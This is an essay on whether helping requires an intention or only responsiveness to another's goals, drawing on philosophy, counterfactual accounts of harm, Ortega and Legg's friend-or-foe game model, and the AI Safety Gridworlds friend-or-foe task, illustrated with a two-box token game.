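# Whether Helping Requires an Intention or Only Responsiveness to Another's Goals

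## Three ways a system can leave someone better off

Helping involves a helper and a helpee, for whom things go better because of the helper. Social psychologists have long studied when people help and when they stand by. Bottazzi and Troquard observe in *On Help and Interpersonal Control* that philosophers have mostly asked whether helping is a duty and have written little about what it is. More recently, researchers in artificial intelligence have wanted a definition that a machine could apply. The proposed definitions differ on whether benefiting the helpee is enough, or whether the helper must also respond to what the helpee is trying to do or intend the helpee to succeed.

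A simple game shows how the three ways differ. A dealer, who may be a person or a machine, hides a token in one of two boxes. A player opens one box and keeps the token if it is there. Then they play again.

Dealer A knows nothing about the player and, out of habit, puts the token in box 2 on 60% of rounds. A player who always opens box 2 therefore wins 60% of the time. She would win only 50% of the time if the dealer favoured neither box, so by comparison the habit gains her ten extra tokens per hundred rounds. The same habit harms a player who always opens box 1, because she wins only 40% of the time. Dealer B studies how the player chooses and places the token where she is likely to look. Dealer C finds out what the player wants and places the token so that she gets it.

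The game adapts a test from *Modeling Friends and Foes* (2018), in which the DeepMind researchers Ortega and Legg wanted to detect friendly and hostile behaviour from raw data. They simulated two-armed slot machines in which only one arm pays each round, and gave each machine a built-in 60 to 40 bias towards the second arm.

While the player wants tokens, Dealers B and C may put the token in the same box on every round. But if she has bet a friend that she will lose, Dealer B, which tracks only where she looks, keeps giving her tokens, while Dealer C puts them in the other box. Dealer B is strategy-responsive, meaning that its behaviour would change if her way of choosing changed, whereas Dealer C is goal-responsive because it would adjust in her favour if her goal changed. Dealer C probably has to be strategy-responsive as well, since it cannot get her what she wants without some idea of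 which box she will open.

On one view, a dealer helps her if the result is good for her, so even Dealer A helps as long as she favours box 2. *A Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Decision-Making for Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) gives a definition of this kind for artificial agents, under which one agent is friendly to another if the other's needs shrink when it is present, and an adversary if they grow. The definition does not depend on what the agent was responding to or aiming at.

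Another answer is that helping means responding to someone's goal. According to Bottazzi and Troquard, a helper ensures that if the helpee tries to bring something about, it happens. The helpee has to be trying, but she need not accept the help or even notice it, and the helper need not have formed an intention. Dealer C is the natural candidate for a helper in this sense, whatever its internal workings.

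On the remaining answer, helping requires an intention. The philosopher Raimo Tuomela, for example, holds that someone helps only if they intend to contribute to the other's goal. Dealer C may not meet this condition. If it is a program that reads the player's stated wish and looks up a box in a table, it responds to her goal, but someone could still deny that it intends anything.

### Four things the word "help" can report

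Part of the difficulty is that the word "help" can describe a result. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, used a short story about a company chairman that ends by reporting that "the environment was helped". The phrase means that the environment ended up better off, but leaves open whether anyone was trying to achieve that.

"Help" can also describe something a particular agent did that made the difference. Bottazzi and Troquard give the example of a football that bounces off a defender into his own net. The defender helped the attacker score. He didn't want to, and the attacker hadn't counted on him, but where he stood was his own doing.

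An attempt to help is different because it can fail. Pfattheicher, Nielsen and Thielmann (2022), in *Prosocial behavior and altruism*, use the example of someone who prays in private for a friend's recovery, because the person is trying to do the friend good but the prayer probably changes nothing. Bottazzi and Troquard account for such cases by distinguishing successful help from tentative help. In their example, an assistant can switch on a light for somebody only by hitting a distant button with a juggling ball. If he throws and misses, he has helped tentatively.

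Help can also be a trait. When we call a person helpful, we are saying something about how she would act on other days and with other people, and a single act is weak evidence of that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* entry describes a man who never does anything unless it is best for himself. Each of his acts could still be motivated partly by concern for others, but most people would hesitate to call him altruistic. Similarly, a dealer that secures one token for one player is not necessarily helpful.

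In the game, some of the four reports can be true while others are false. Dealer A gives the player a good result without attempting anything on her behalf. If Dealer C misjudges which box she will open, it has attempted to benefit her but given her nothing. The disagreement over the three dealers is mainly about acts, specifically what must be added to a benefit before it counts as something the dealer did for her.

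### Definitions with and without an intention

In a passage that Bottazzi and Troquard quote from the *Encyclopedia of Social Psychology* (2007), Shelley Dean Kilpatrick describes helping behaviour as providing aid or benefit to another person. "It does not matter what the motivation of ...", she writes, only that the recipient gets the assistance. She distinguishes helping from altruistic behaviour, which requires a particular motivation, and from prosocial behaviour, which she treats as a wider class that includes anything cooperative or friendly.

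*Prosocial Involvement as a Positive Youth Development Construct*, a review of research on young people, reports that the social psychologist Bierhoff uses "helping" for every form of support between people and "prosocial" only for acts that aim to improve the other's situation. Kilpatrick instead treats "prosocial" as the broader term, but neither of them makes an intention part of helping itself.

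Few researchers say which usage they follow. Pfattheicher and colleagues went through four leading psychology journals from January 2010 to May 2021 and found 273 articles with some form of "prosocial" or "altruism" in the title, abstract or keywords. Only 70 of them contained a definition. The definitions of prosocial behaviour that they collected include one that asks only that the act benefit another, one that asks only that the actor intend a benefit, and one that asks for both. The private prayer is prosocial if intention suffices, and not if there must be a benefit. (A further definition appeals to neither, and counts whatever the actor's society values.)

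Kopp, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2024), in *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour*, are among those who require both a benefit and an aim to produce it. Their definition, meant to apply to children and other primates, has three requirements: the act directly benefits someone else, the actor aims at that benefit, and the actor could have done otherwise. This excludes accidental benefits. If an animal in a tree drops a piece of fruit and another picks it up below, Kopp and colleagues would call it sharing only if the first animal had noticed the second or was answering a request. They also exclude failed attempts, because a researcher can see that an animal has gained something but would have to guess what an unsuccessful helper had been trying to do.

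This is closer to Kilpatrick's definition than it looks. She sets aside the helper's "motivation", and Kopp and colleagues also leave the actor's motives open. A motive is a person's further reason for intending something. In an example from Pfattheicher and colleagues, an employee flatters a superior in the hope of promotion. The employee intends the superior to feel good, and the motive is the promotion. A Dealer C that earns a commission on every token the player finds would likewise intend her success as a means to the commission. One act can also have several motives, as when the driver in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy slows down near children both for their sake and to avoid a penalty. On a narrow reading, then, Kilpatrick rules out only questions about why the helper wanted to assist. But she also insists that nothing matters except the recipient's being assisted, which suggests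 a stronger reading on which the football defender would count as helping. It is unclear from her wording which she means.

Foresight is a third case, and it is easily mistaken for intention. In Knobe's story, a vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will raise profits and also help the environment. The chairman replies that he does not care at all about helping the environment and wants as much profit as he can get, and he approves the programme. He foresees the benefit but does not act in order to produce it. Of the people in a Manhattan park who read this version, 77% said that he had not helped the environment intentionally. The experiment had only 78 participants, divided between this story and a matching one about harm, which drew very different answers, but a larger study has since replicated the result for the helpful version. *Quantifying the Knobe effect* (Schmidt-Petri,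 Labarca-Pinto and Schröder, 2026) reports that 92.5% of 1,143 people from a random sample of the German population gave the same answer.

Some philosophers think that foresight is enough for help. In *Helping Others in Interaction*, Salice and Satne (2020) start from a working definition on which a helper contributes to the helpee's goal and predicts that the helpee will benefit. That excludes the defender, who did not predict any benefit. It would include a Dealer B that cared only about testing its forecasts of the player's choices, provided it knew that she wanted tokens and would gain from its placements. Salice and Satne caution that the distinction between intended and merely foreseen contributions does not match the one between altruism and selfishness. The flattering employee, for example, is selfish but intends the good he does.

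### Goals, strategies and what would have happened otherwise

Salice and Satne use "goal" in the dictionary sense of "an aim or desired result". Welfare is how well things actually go for a person, and what someone aims for can differ from what is good for them. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions people who, like the Stoics, deny that physical pain is bad for them. Such a person may not have relief as a goal, but someone who eases their pain may still do them good.

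A person's request can also differ from her goal. Bottazzi and Troquard cite a 2013 study by Alia Martin and Kristina Olson in which an experimenter asked three-year-olds for an object that would not serve the experimenter's purpose. The children overrode the request in favour of what they thought best for the adult. Bottazzi and Troquard count this as help, which they class as paternalistic. Dealer C's whole task is to find out "what the player wants", and that can mean taking her at her word or working out the result she is trying to reach. Serving her welfare would be a different task, which might mean getting her to stop gambling.

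In game theory terms, Dealer B needs to know the player's strategy, and Dealer C needs to know her utilities as well. A strategy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions, and it may include chance. One of the players that Ortega and Legg simulated picked an arm by tossing a fair coin on each of 1,000 rounds; another pulled the first arm 500 times and then the second arm 500 times. A tally of the pulls would look almost the same for both, but only the second player's rule lets a machine predict each pull. A utility is a number representing how much an agent prefers an outcome. Ortega and Legg gave their player a utility of 1 for pulling the arm that pays and 0 for pulling the other. For the player with a bet on losing, the two utilities are swapped.

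To call a dealer responsive is to make a counterfactual claim, a claim about what it would have done in other circumstances. The formal study of action has long used such claims to say who brought something about. On one traditional condition, which Bottazzi and Troquard discuss and some logicians reject, an agent brings about a result only if it would not have occurred had the agent acted differently. The defender may well satisfy that condition, since the ball might have gone wide had he stood a yard to the left. But he would presumably have stood in the same place had the attacker been aiming at the other corner, so although the goal depended on him, his position did not depend on what the attacker wanted.

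Counterfactuals are hard to check just by watching. If the player has always opened box 2 and found the token there, a dealer that never uses box 1 and a dealer that follows her choices have produced identical records. An experimenter could tell them apart with an intervention, which means changing one part of a situation from outside to find out what else changes with it. Here, the experimenter would make her open box 1 for a while and see whether the token moves. Ortega and Legg did much the same when they set the coin-tossing player and the predictable player against each of their machines. The machine with only its built-in lean paid both players at about the same rate. A machine made to be friendly paid the predictable player more, and two hostile ones paid that player less. Switching the player's strategy identifies a Dealer B, but to identify a Dealer C, the experimenter would have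 to change what the player is trying to get.

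## Help as a better outcome

If helping a person just means leaving her better off, an experimenter testing for help needs to change only the dealer, not the player's choices or goals. By this definition, the dealer helped the player if she wins more tokens with it than she would have won without it, whatever it was responding to.

Philosophers have worked out this idea mainly for harm. On the counterfactual comparative account, an action or event harms a person if she would have been better off on balance without it, and benefits her if she would have been worse off. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, call this the most widely accepted definition and turn it into formulas. Instead of "without it", they compare the action with a chosen default action. Let a be the action, y its outcome, ā the default action, z an outcome that the default might have had, and U the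 affected person's utility. Leaving out background conditions, the formulas are:

benefit = Σ P(z | a, y) × max{0, U(a, y) − U(ā, z)}

harm = Σ P(z | a, y) × max{0, U(ā, z) − U(a, y)}

The sum runs over the outcomes the default might have led to, and P is the probability of each outcome given what actually happened. Because of the "max", the first formula counts only the outcomes that would have left the person worse off, and the second only those that would have left her better off. Neither formula has a term for what the agent wanted or knew. Richens and colleagues point out that the agent may know nothing about the person's preferences, and that the formulas also cover natural events.

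They also prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default. For example, a player who always opens box 2 gets ten more tokens per hundred rounds from Dealer A than from a dealer that tosses a fair coin, and those ten tokens are the benefit minus the harm. The size of each depends on where the fair dealer would have put the token in each round, which nobody can observe. If the two dealers would have disagreed as rarely as possible, the benefit is ten tokens and the harm is zero, but if they would have disagreed as often as possible, the benefit is fifty and the harm is forty.

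A critique with the same main title, *Counterfactual Harm* (2025), raises this problem for medicine. A trial can show how often patients recover under each of two treatments, but not how many patients would have recovered under one and died under the other. It therefore gives only upper and lower limits on how many patients a treatment harms. For the dealers, the net figure is enough to show that the player did better.

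The robotics definition of friend and adversary in *A Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Decision-Making for Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* makes the same kind of comparison, with the other agent's absence as the baseline. A robot's needs range from safety and energy up to teamwork and learning. Suppose that robot R₁ is doing task T in state ψ when R₂ comes into view. If N stands for the needs of R₁, then:

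- R₂ is friendly if N(ψ ∪ R₂, T) − N(ψ, T) < 0
- R₂ is neutral if N(ψ ∪ R₂, T) − N(ψ, T) = 0
- R₂ is an adversary if N(ψ ∪ R₂, T) − N(ψ, T) > 0

An obstacle counts as an adversary by this test because the robot uses energy to get around it. The paper distinguishes "unintentional" adversaries, such as obstacles, from enemies that set out to do damage, but it uses the same formulas for both. By the same reasoning, a wall that happened to shield the robot from an enemy would count as friendly.

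### Rain, crops and causal verbs

People often say that mindless things help, even if a "friendly wall" sounds odd. Rain helps crops and a tailwind helps a runner, just as the environment "was helped" in Knobe's story. Defining help as a better outcome also has a practical advantage. A patient choosing a drug mostly wants to know whether it will leave her better off, and her doctor can look for evidence of that without a theory of anyone's mind.

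The psychologist Phillip Wolff argues in *Representing Causation* (2007) that people represent causation as a pattern of forces, which would explain why verbs like *help* do not require a mind. He showed participants realistic 3-D animations, in which a physics simulator calculated each object's path from the forces he had entered, and asked them to categorise what they saw. Their judgements depended on several forces together rather than on any single one.

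A boat and a buoy illustrate the pattern. If the boat is already heading for the buoy and the wind pushes it the same way until it arrives, the wind enables or helps it to get there. If the boat is heading elsewhere and the wind drives it to the buoy, the wind causes it to go there. If the boat is heading for the buoy and the wind keeps it away, the wind prevents it from arriving. Helping therefore requires that the thing being helped already tends toward the result. Crops are already growing, so the rain needs only to promote that growth.

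This is good evidence that a helper need not have a mind, but weaker evidence that helping means making the outcome better. On the force account, the wind helps the boat even if the boat would have reached the buoy without it. Wolff presents his model as a rival to counterfactual theories of causation.

### Two ropes

Suppose a woman is drowning, and two strangers each throw her a rope at the same moment. She grabs both ropes, and the strangers pull her out. If either stranger had done nothing, the other would have saved her. On the simple comparative account, neither of them benefited her.

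The literature on harm has the same problem, often in cases where one event causes an outcome that another would otherwise have caused. In an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits him. He would have died anyway, so the heart attack apparently did him no harm. Bradley thinks the notion of harm is too confused to keep.

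Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, think that a better theory of causation can rescue it. They use a definition of "actual cause" with three conditions:

1. The cause and the effect both happened.
2. If the cause had been different, the effect would have been different too, perhaps with some other facts held as they actually were.
3. The cause has no unnecessary parts.

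Suppose first that the second stranger is only a backup, who will throw a rope if the first does not. The first stranger throws and the second keeps his rope. To apply the second condition, we remove the first throw but hold fixed that the second stranger threw nothing. The woman would then drown, so the first throw caused her rescue.

This method does not work for either stranger when both throw at once. If we take away either throw and hold the other fixed, the woman still survives. She drowns only if we take away both, so the two throws together are a cause and each is part of it. This fits the intuition that the strangers saved her together. But Beckers and colleagues define harm in terms of causes, not parts of causes. If benefit works the same way, the pair of throws benefited the woman, but neither throw did so by itself. We would need a further rule to say that each stranger helped.

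Richens and colleagues handle such cases by choosing which causal paths to count. In their example, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs just before Eve would have stolen them. Alice directly harmed Bob if we ignore that her theft prevented Eve's. The backup rope case works the same way, because we can ignore the first throw's effect on the second stranger. But when both strangers throw at once, neither throw affects the other, so there is no such path to ignore. Each stranger's benefit is zero unless we count the two throws as a single action, so this account does no better on the original puzzle.

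The two groups disagree about which method is safer. Beckers and colleagues object that choosing paths gives a modeller too much freedom to get the desired answer. Richens and colleagues reply that actual causes are too easy to find. In their counterexample, an officer must decide whether to swim out to a drowning soldier. One enemy marksman will shoot the soldier if the officer goes, and another will shoot him if the officer stays. The officer stays and the second marksman kills the soldier. If we hold fixed that the first marksman did not fire, the soldier would have lived had the officer gone. The officer's decision is therefore an actual cause of the death, although the soldier would have died either way.

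One can build a similar case for helping. Suppose one lifeguard will rescue a swimmer if a man on the beach waves, and a second lifeguard will rescue the swimmer if he doesn't. The man keeps still, so the second lifeguard brings the swimmer in. If we hold fixed that the first lifeguard stayed put, the swimmer would have drowned if the man had waved. His keeping still is then an actual cause of the rescue, but it would be strange to thank him for it.

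### Better than what?

Choosing a baseline is also difficult. Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs and decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so simply comparing the two outcomes implies that Batman harmed him. To avoid this, Richens and colleagues make keeping the clubs the default action. Beckers and colleagues use a default utility, a level of well-being below which an outcome can count as harm, and set it at Robin's having no clubs. This level varies with what people can expect, so a customer who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States but not in much of Europe.

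*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) replaces the single level with a range for benefit. If guests at a child's birthday party usually bring presents worth $15 to $20, a cheaper present harms the child, a more expensive one benefits her, and one within the range does neither. An $18 present therefore doesn't benefit her, even though she prefers it to nothing. Under the formulas of Richens and colleagues, it would be a benefit if the default action were to bring no present.

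Setting the default at normal life causes more trouble when someone needs rescuing. For Batman's heart attack, Beckers and colleagues set the default at being alive. If we use that default for the drowning woman, the strangers only bring her back up to it, so they do not benefit her. But the default can be lower. In another of their examples, Veronica pulls Betty out of a river and accidentally breaks Betty's arm. Beckers and colleagues think drowning is a defensible default here, in which case the rescue does Betty no harm. If the default is a rescue without injury, and such a rescue was possible, Veronica harmed her. They accept that reasonable people will disagree about which default to use.

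The dispute is clearest in a medical example that Richens and colleagues devised and Beckers and colleagues reanalysed. Half of all untreated patients die. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have an 80% recovery rate, but the two research groups calculate different figures for harm.

| | Patients who recover | Patients harmed, Richens and colleagues | Patients harmed, Beckers and colleagues |
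|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 10% | 20% |

Richens and colleagues compare each treatment with no treatment. Everyone who dies after Treatment 1 would have died without it, and half of the people killed by Treatment 2 would have lived without treatment. Beckers and colleagues compare each treatment with every available alternative and take a cure as the default. Treatment 1 is followed by death in 20% of patients, and four in five of those patients, or 16% of all patients, would have survived with Treatment 2. Treatment 2 causes all of the deaths that follow it.

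Beckers and colleagues object that if no treatment is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, which would make doing nothing preferable to Treatment 2. But this follows only if the doctor cares about harm alone. Richens and colleagues multiply harm by λ, a measure of how averse to harm the decision-maker is, and subtract the result from expected utility. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and doing nothing scores 0.5, so Treatment 2 is better when λ is below 3.

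The no-treatment default also gives more sensible figures for benefit. Treatment 1 saves 30% of patients who would otherwise have died, and Treatment 2 saves 40%. If the default is a cure, neither treatment benefits anyone, because no patient can end up better than cured. A cure is therefore a poor standard for judging whether the doctors helped, though it may be a reasonable one for judging harm in a hospital.

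In the two-box game, the choice of baseline can even reverse the answer. Compared with a fair dealer, Dealer A harms a player who always opens box 1. But without any dealer the player would win nothing, so Dealer A is friendly by the robotics test. Richens and colleagues think this is as it should be, because asking whether an action was harmful is like asking whether a treatment was effective, and both questions are incomplete without a stated comparison. That seems right for benefit. But a player who asks whether the dealer was helping her may want to know what it was doing with her choices or wishes, and she can't learn that from any baseline.

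### Luck, unsought benefits and a willing child

On the comparative view, a person can help by luck. If Dealer A's habit happens to suit the player, it benefits her, just as rain benefits a farmer. If a second player at the table always opens box 1, a token in box 2 is good for the first player and bad for the second. A defender of the view can accept this, since the same rain may be bad for someone else. But "helped" then describes only the effect on each person, not anything the dealer did for one of them.

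Unsought benefits are harder to classify as help. Suppose that Batman does give Robin the clubs, and Robin, who had never wanted to play golf, turns out to love it. Robin is better off, but if someone says that Batman helped him, it is natural to ask what Batman helped him to do. Wolff's account suggests that this question arises because Robin was not already heading towards golf, so Batman caused him to take it up rather than helping him along. A person can benefit from an outcome without having been heading towards it, so treating "help" and "benefit" as equivalent hides this difference.

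Whether an outcome is better also depends on whose ranking of outcomes we use. Beckers and colleagues usually use the affected person's own utilities but allow exceptions. When a parent refuses a child ice cream, we might use the parent's ranking instead of the child's. In the game, a player who has bet on losing is worse off by her own utilities each time she finds a token, though an observer counting tokens would say the dealer was doing her good. The player's goal can therefore affect whether an outcome counts as a benefit, even if that goal has no effect on the dealer.

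The view works best for cases where people mean well but don't help. In *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, which reports experiments on how people judge helpers, Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg describe a young child who wants to help with the grocery shopping but makes it take longer than if the parent had gone alone. Wu and colleagues argue that to establish that the child didn't help, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened without the child. An account based only on intentions would miss that the child didn't help.

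Even here, someone can be better off without getting help with their goal. If the parent enjoyed the child's company enough to make the afternoon better on balance, the child benefited the parent without helping with the shopping.

### Three dealers with the same record

Suppose the player always opens box 2, and Dealer A's habit has become so strong that it always puts the token there, as the other two dealers do. Each dealer then gives her 100 tokens per hundred rounds, 50 more than a fair dealer would. The comparative view is right that the three dealers' help was equally effective.

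They would differ only if the player's choices or goal changed. The formulas for benefit cannot capture such a change, because they vary the dealer's action and keep the player the same.

Averaging the benefit over many players, as a defender might propose, distinguishes the dealers only because the players differ and Dealer B adjusts to each of them. If half the players always open box 1 and half always open box 2, Dealer A's gains and losses cancel out, while Dealer B gains every player 50 tokens per hundred rounds. If everyone opens box 2, the averages are equal again, although Dealer A still ignores the players and Dealer B still follows them.

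## Systems that adapt to another's strategy

Dealers A and B behave differently only when the player changes, so a definition that distinguishes them has to describe how a dealer's behavior depends on the player's. Ortega and Legg propose a definition based on whether the player's environment reacts to her strategy. Her environment is whatever she faces, such as a slot machine, an opponent or a teammate. It is friendly if it reacts in ways that raise her payoff and adversarial if it reacts in ways that lower it. An environment that does not react is indifferent, even if she happens to do well in it.

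The player benefits from knowing whether she is dealing with a friend or a foe. She should be predictable with a friend, so that the friend can put the token where she will look, and as unpredictable as possible with a foe. If she mistakes a very capable friend for a foe and tosses a coin to decide where to look, she finds the token only half the time when she could have found it nearly always.

### Why game theory has trouble with friends

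In game theory, each player tries to do well according to a table of payoffs. The word "adversary" has a clear meaning in zero-sum games, where one player loses whatever the other gains. Suppose the dealer keeps every token that the player misses. Her best plan is then a maximin strategy, the one with the best worst case. She chooses by tossing a fair coin and wins half the tokens on average, wherever the dealer puts them. She can reason as though the dealer wanted her to lose, because the game is zero-sum.

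Most games are not zero-sum, and Ortega and Legg point out that in these games the players' payoffs need not be related. A café owner who cuts prices only to attract more customers may still ruin the café next door. Ortega and Legg find "friendly" and "indifferent" as hard to express as "adversarial". If the dealer's payoffs rise when the player wins, game theorists can predict that it will place the token well for her, but they have no standard term for saying whether it is her friend.

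Littman (2001), in *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games*, gave learning programs two rules for valuing a situation. A program playing with a friend uses the best result the two players could reach together, while a program playing against a foe uses the best result it can guarantee on its own. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, object that each rule suits only a narrow class of games, and that one can hardly check in advance whether a game belongs to that class. They add that when several outcomes are equally good, the players still need a way to settle on the same one. The two-box game has this problem even with a friendly dealer, since meeting at box 1 is as good as meeting at box 2.

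A scale can replace the two categories. *Reactive bandits with attitude* (Ortega, Kim and Lee, 2015) describes slot machines with a single "attitude" parameter that runs from cooperative to fully adversarial. Ortega and Legg later extended the idea to any game in which two players each choose from a list of actions.

### One formula for friends and foes

Let x be the box the player opens, z the box that holds the token, and U(x, z) her utility. Each side has a prior strategy Q, which is what it would do if it knew nothing about the other, and moves from there to a strategy P. The model scores each pair of strategies by a quantity J:

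J = Σ P(x)P(z)U(x, z) − (1/α) D(P(X)‖Q(X)) − (1/β) D(P(Z)‖Q(Z))

The first term is the player's expected utility. The other two are penalties for departing from a prior strategy, one for the player and one for the dealer. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P log(P/Q), which is zero when a strategy matches its prior and grows as it moves away. The number α determines how easily the player can adapt, and setting it to zero holds her to her prior strategy. The number β does the same for the dealer, but it can also be negative.

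A dealer with a positive β is a friend and chooses its placements to maximize J, while a dealer with a negative β is a foe and minimizes J. A negative β also reverses the sign of the dealer's penalty term, so departing from habit raises J and is penalized for a foe as well as a friend. The magnitude of β determines the dealer's power to react. When it is close to zero, the penalty is so large that the dealer keeps to its habit, and when it is large, there is almost no penalty.

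For example, suppose that a friendly dealer with β = 1 habitually uses box 1 on 40% of rounds, and that the player always opens box 1. If the dealer keeps to its habit, J is 0.40. If it always uses box 1, the player wins every round, but the penalty for changing the habit is about 0.92, so J falls to 0.08. The dealer does best by using box 1 on 64% of rounds, which gives the player an expected utility of 0.64. The penalty is then 0.12, so J is 0.52.

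At that best point, moving a little more probability from one box to the other would neither raise nor lower J. Ortega and Legg use this condition to derive the dealer's best response to any strategy of the player's:

P(z) ∝ Q(z) · exp(β · Σ P(x)U(x, z))

The sum over the boxes she might open gives her expected utility if the token is at z. The dealer multiplies its habitual probability for each box by a factor that depends on how good that box would be for her. The symbol ∝ means that the results must still be scaled to add up to 1.

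Ortega and Legg describe a reactive dealer as having privileged information about the player's strategy, gained from experience or by spying, and they connect the size of β to how much of that information the dealer uses. So β does not separate the dealer's ability to help from its willingness. A dealer with a small positive β might be trying hard to help the player while knowing little about her strategy, or it might know her strategy perfectly and make little effort. She gets the same tokens in either case, but judging how much the dealer was trying to help requires knowing which case it was.

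### The two-box game in numbers

Ortega and Legg simulated four slot machines that all had the prior (0.4, 0.6) and differed only in β. In the two-box game, these correspond to four dealers with the same habit of favouring box 2. As before, the player gets 1 for finding the token and 0 for missing it.

Take the predictable player, who opens box 1 for 500 rounds and then box 2 for 500. The dealer knows her rule, so in effect it meets a player who always opens box 1, followed by one who always opens box 2. For the friendly dealer with β = 1, the steps are:

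- While she opens box 1, the weight on box 1 is 0.4 × e = 1.087 and the weight on box 2 is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. She wins 1.087 / 1.687 = 64% of these rounds.
- While she opens box 2, the weight on box 2 is 0.6 × e = 1.631 and the weight on box 1 is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. She wins 1.631 / 2.031 = 80% of these rounds.
- Over all 1,000 rounds, she wins the average of the two, which is 72%.

The same steps give the other dealers' figures.

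| Dealer | β | Win rate while opening box 1 | Win rate while opening box 2 | Predictable player overall | Player who tosses a fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 1 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Adversarial | −1 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Very adversarial | −2 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.50 |

When the player tosses a fair coin, her expected utility is 0.5 wherever the token is. The dealer therefore multiplies both of its habitual probabilities by the same factor, and after scaling they are 0.4 and 0.6 again. All four dealers place tokens in the same way and the player wins half the time with each, so nobody could tell the friend from the worst foe by analysing the record, however many rounds it covered.

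Choosing by coin toss protects the player from a hostile dealer, but it also prevents her from finding out whether the dealer is hostile. To learn the dealer's attitude, she has to play predictably for a while, which costs her about 37 tokens per hundred rounds with the very adversarial dealer.

One predictable strategy may not be enough either, because a player who always opens box 2 and wins 80% of the time could be facing the friendly dealer in the table or an indifferent one with a stronger habit. She could tell which by switching to box 1, and in the model she could also calculate β. The friendly dealer cuts its use of box 2 from 80% to 36%, so the odds that it uses box 2 fall from about 4.08 to about 0.55, a factor of 7.4. This factor always equals e^(2β).

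A player who knows only that a machine is friendly can still make the wrong choice, because the best choice also depends on how friendly it is. In another simulation, Ortega and Legg gave a player four arms with variable payoffs. The arm with the highest average payoff also varied the least, and it was the best choice when the machine was indifferent. As the machine became friendlier, the best choice switched to arms with lower averages and more variable payoffs, because the machine could shift those payoffs more easily.

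### A test for reaction

Ortega and Legg also suggest estimating I(π; z | x) to detect whether an environment reacts at all. Here π is the player's strategy, x is the box she opens, and z is the box with the token. I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and the bar means that we already know x. In the two-box game, we would take the rounds in which she opened box 1 and check whether knowing her strategy helps to predict where the token was, then do the same for box 2.

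Comparing rounds with the same action matters because many things respond to what people do without responding to their strategies. A vending machine delivers crisps to anyone who presses the right button, whether he chose it out of habit or by tossing a coin. Once we know which button he pressed, also knowing his strategy doesn't help us predict what will come out, so the mutual information is zero. If it is above zero, Ortega and Legg conclude that the environment can "spy" on the player's strategy. An environment can do this by remembering the player's past choices, since they carry information about her strategy.

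The test works only if the player's strategies sometimes open the same box. If she uses only "always box 1" and "always box 2", the box she opens reveals her strategy, and the measure is zero even for a friendly dealer. She could instead alternate between long spells of coin tossing and long spells of always opening box 1. With the friendly dealer in the table, the token is in box 1 on 40% of the coin-tossing rounds in which she opens that box, but on 64% of rounds in the always-box-1 spells.

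The test detects whether a dealer reacts to the player's strategy, but not whether the reaction helps or hurts her. Suppose a friend with β = 1 and a foe with β = −1 both use each box half the time by default. If the player tosses a coin, both dealers keep to that default. If she always opens box 1, the friend puts the token there on 73% of rounds and the foe on 27%. These figures are equally far from 50%, so her strategy is as informative about the foe's placements as about the friend's. The measure does not include her utilities, so we would also have to check whether she wins more or less when the dealer reacts.

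A positive result can also occur because the player is adapting to the dealer. Suppose an indifferent dealer usually puts the token in box 1 on weekdays and in box 2 at weekends. The player has noticed, so she mostly opens box 1 on weekdays and box 2 at weekends. Her strategy then helps to predict where the token is, even among rounds in which she opened the same box. An experimenter could rule out this explanation by assigning her strategies at random.

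The test also misses help that suits every strategy. If a generous dealer could put a token in both boxes and always did, the player would win every round, but the mutual information would be zero. The dealer would count as indifferent in the sense that it does not react. That is a reasonable technical use of the word, but not reacting is no evidence that a dealer doesn't care about the player.

A second method that Ortega and Legg describe does estimate the direction. The player starts with a range of guesses about the dealer's β and habit, and updates the probability of each guess after every round. She then draws one guess at random, weighted by probability, and plays the best response to it. Ortega and colleagues had used this method for their slot machines. Because the model describes only a single round, the method depends on further assumptions, such as that the dealer's attitude stays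 the same.

### Three rooms with two boxes

The previous year, a DeepMind group that included both Ortega and Legg had turned the same problem into a task for learning programs. Their paper, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), presents a set of small grid worlds for testing whether artificial agents behave safely. In the friend-or-foe task, the agent starts in one of three rooms and walks to one of two boxes, only one of which contains a reward. A friend chooses which box holds the reward in the green room, a foe chooses in the red room, and the choice is random in the white room.

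The friend and the foe both predict the agent's next choice from its past choices, with more weight on recent ones. The friend puts the reward in the box the agent seems most likely to choose, and the foe puts it in the least likely box. The agent should therefore pick one box and stick to it in the green room, but choose at random in the red room. In the white room, it only has to learn which box has the reward more often.

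Leike and colleagues trained two learning algorithms that were recent at the time, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both did well with the friend. With the foe, Rainbow hit on an odd solution. It walked upwards into a wall and kept pushing until one of its random exploratory moves took it left or right, so that chance chose the box. This worked reasonably well while the program explored often, but the researchers gradually reduced its exploration to 1% of moves, and its results became poor. A2C learned to choose at random and came close to the best possible score in all three rooms. (The researchers took "best possible" to mean the best that an agent could do with a fixed strategy and no memory.)

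The stated question was how an agent can detect and adapt to "friendly and adversarial intentions". The experiment is better evidence about adapting than about detecting. The researchers trained each agent in each room separately, so it could learn which actions were rewarded there without working out what kind of room it was in. The "intentions" were also very simple, consisting of a forecast and a rule for placing the reward.

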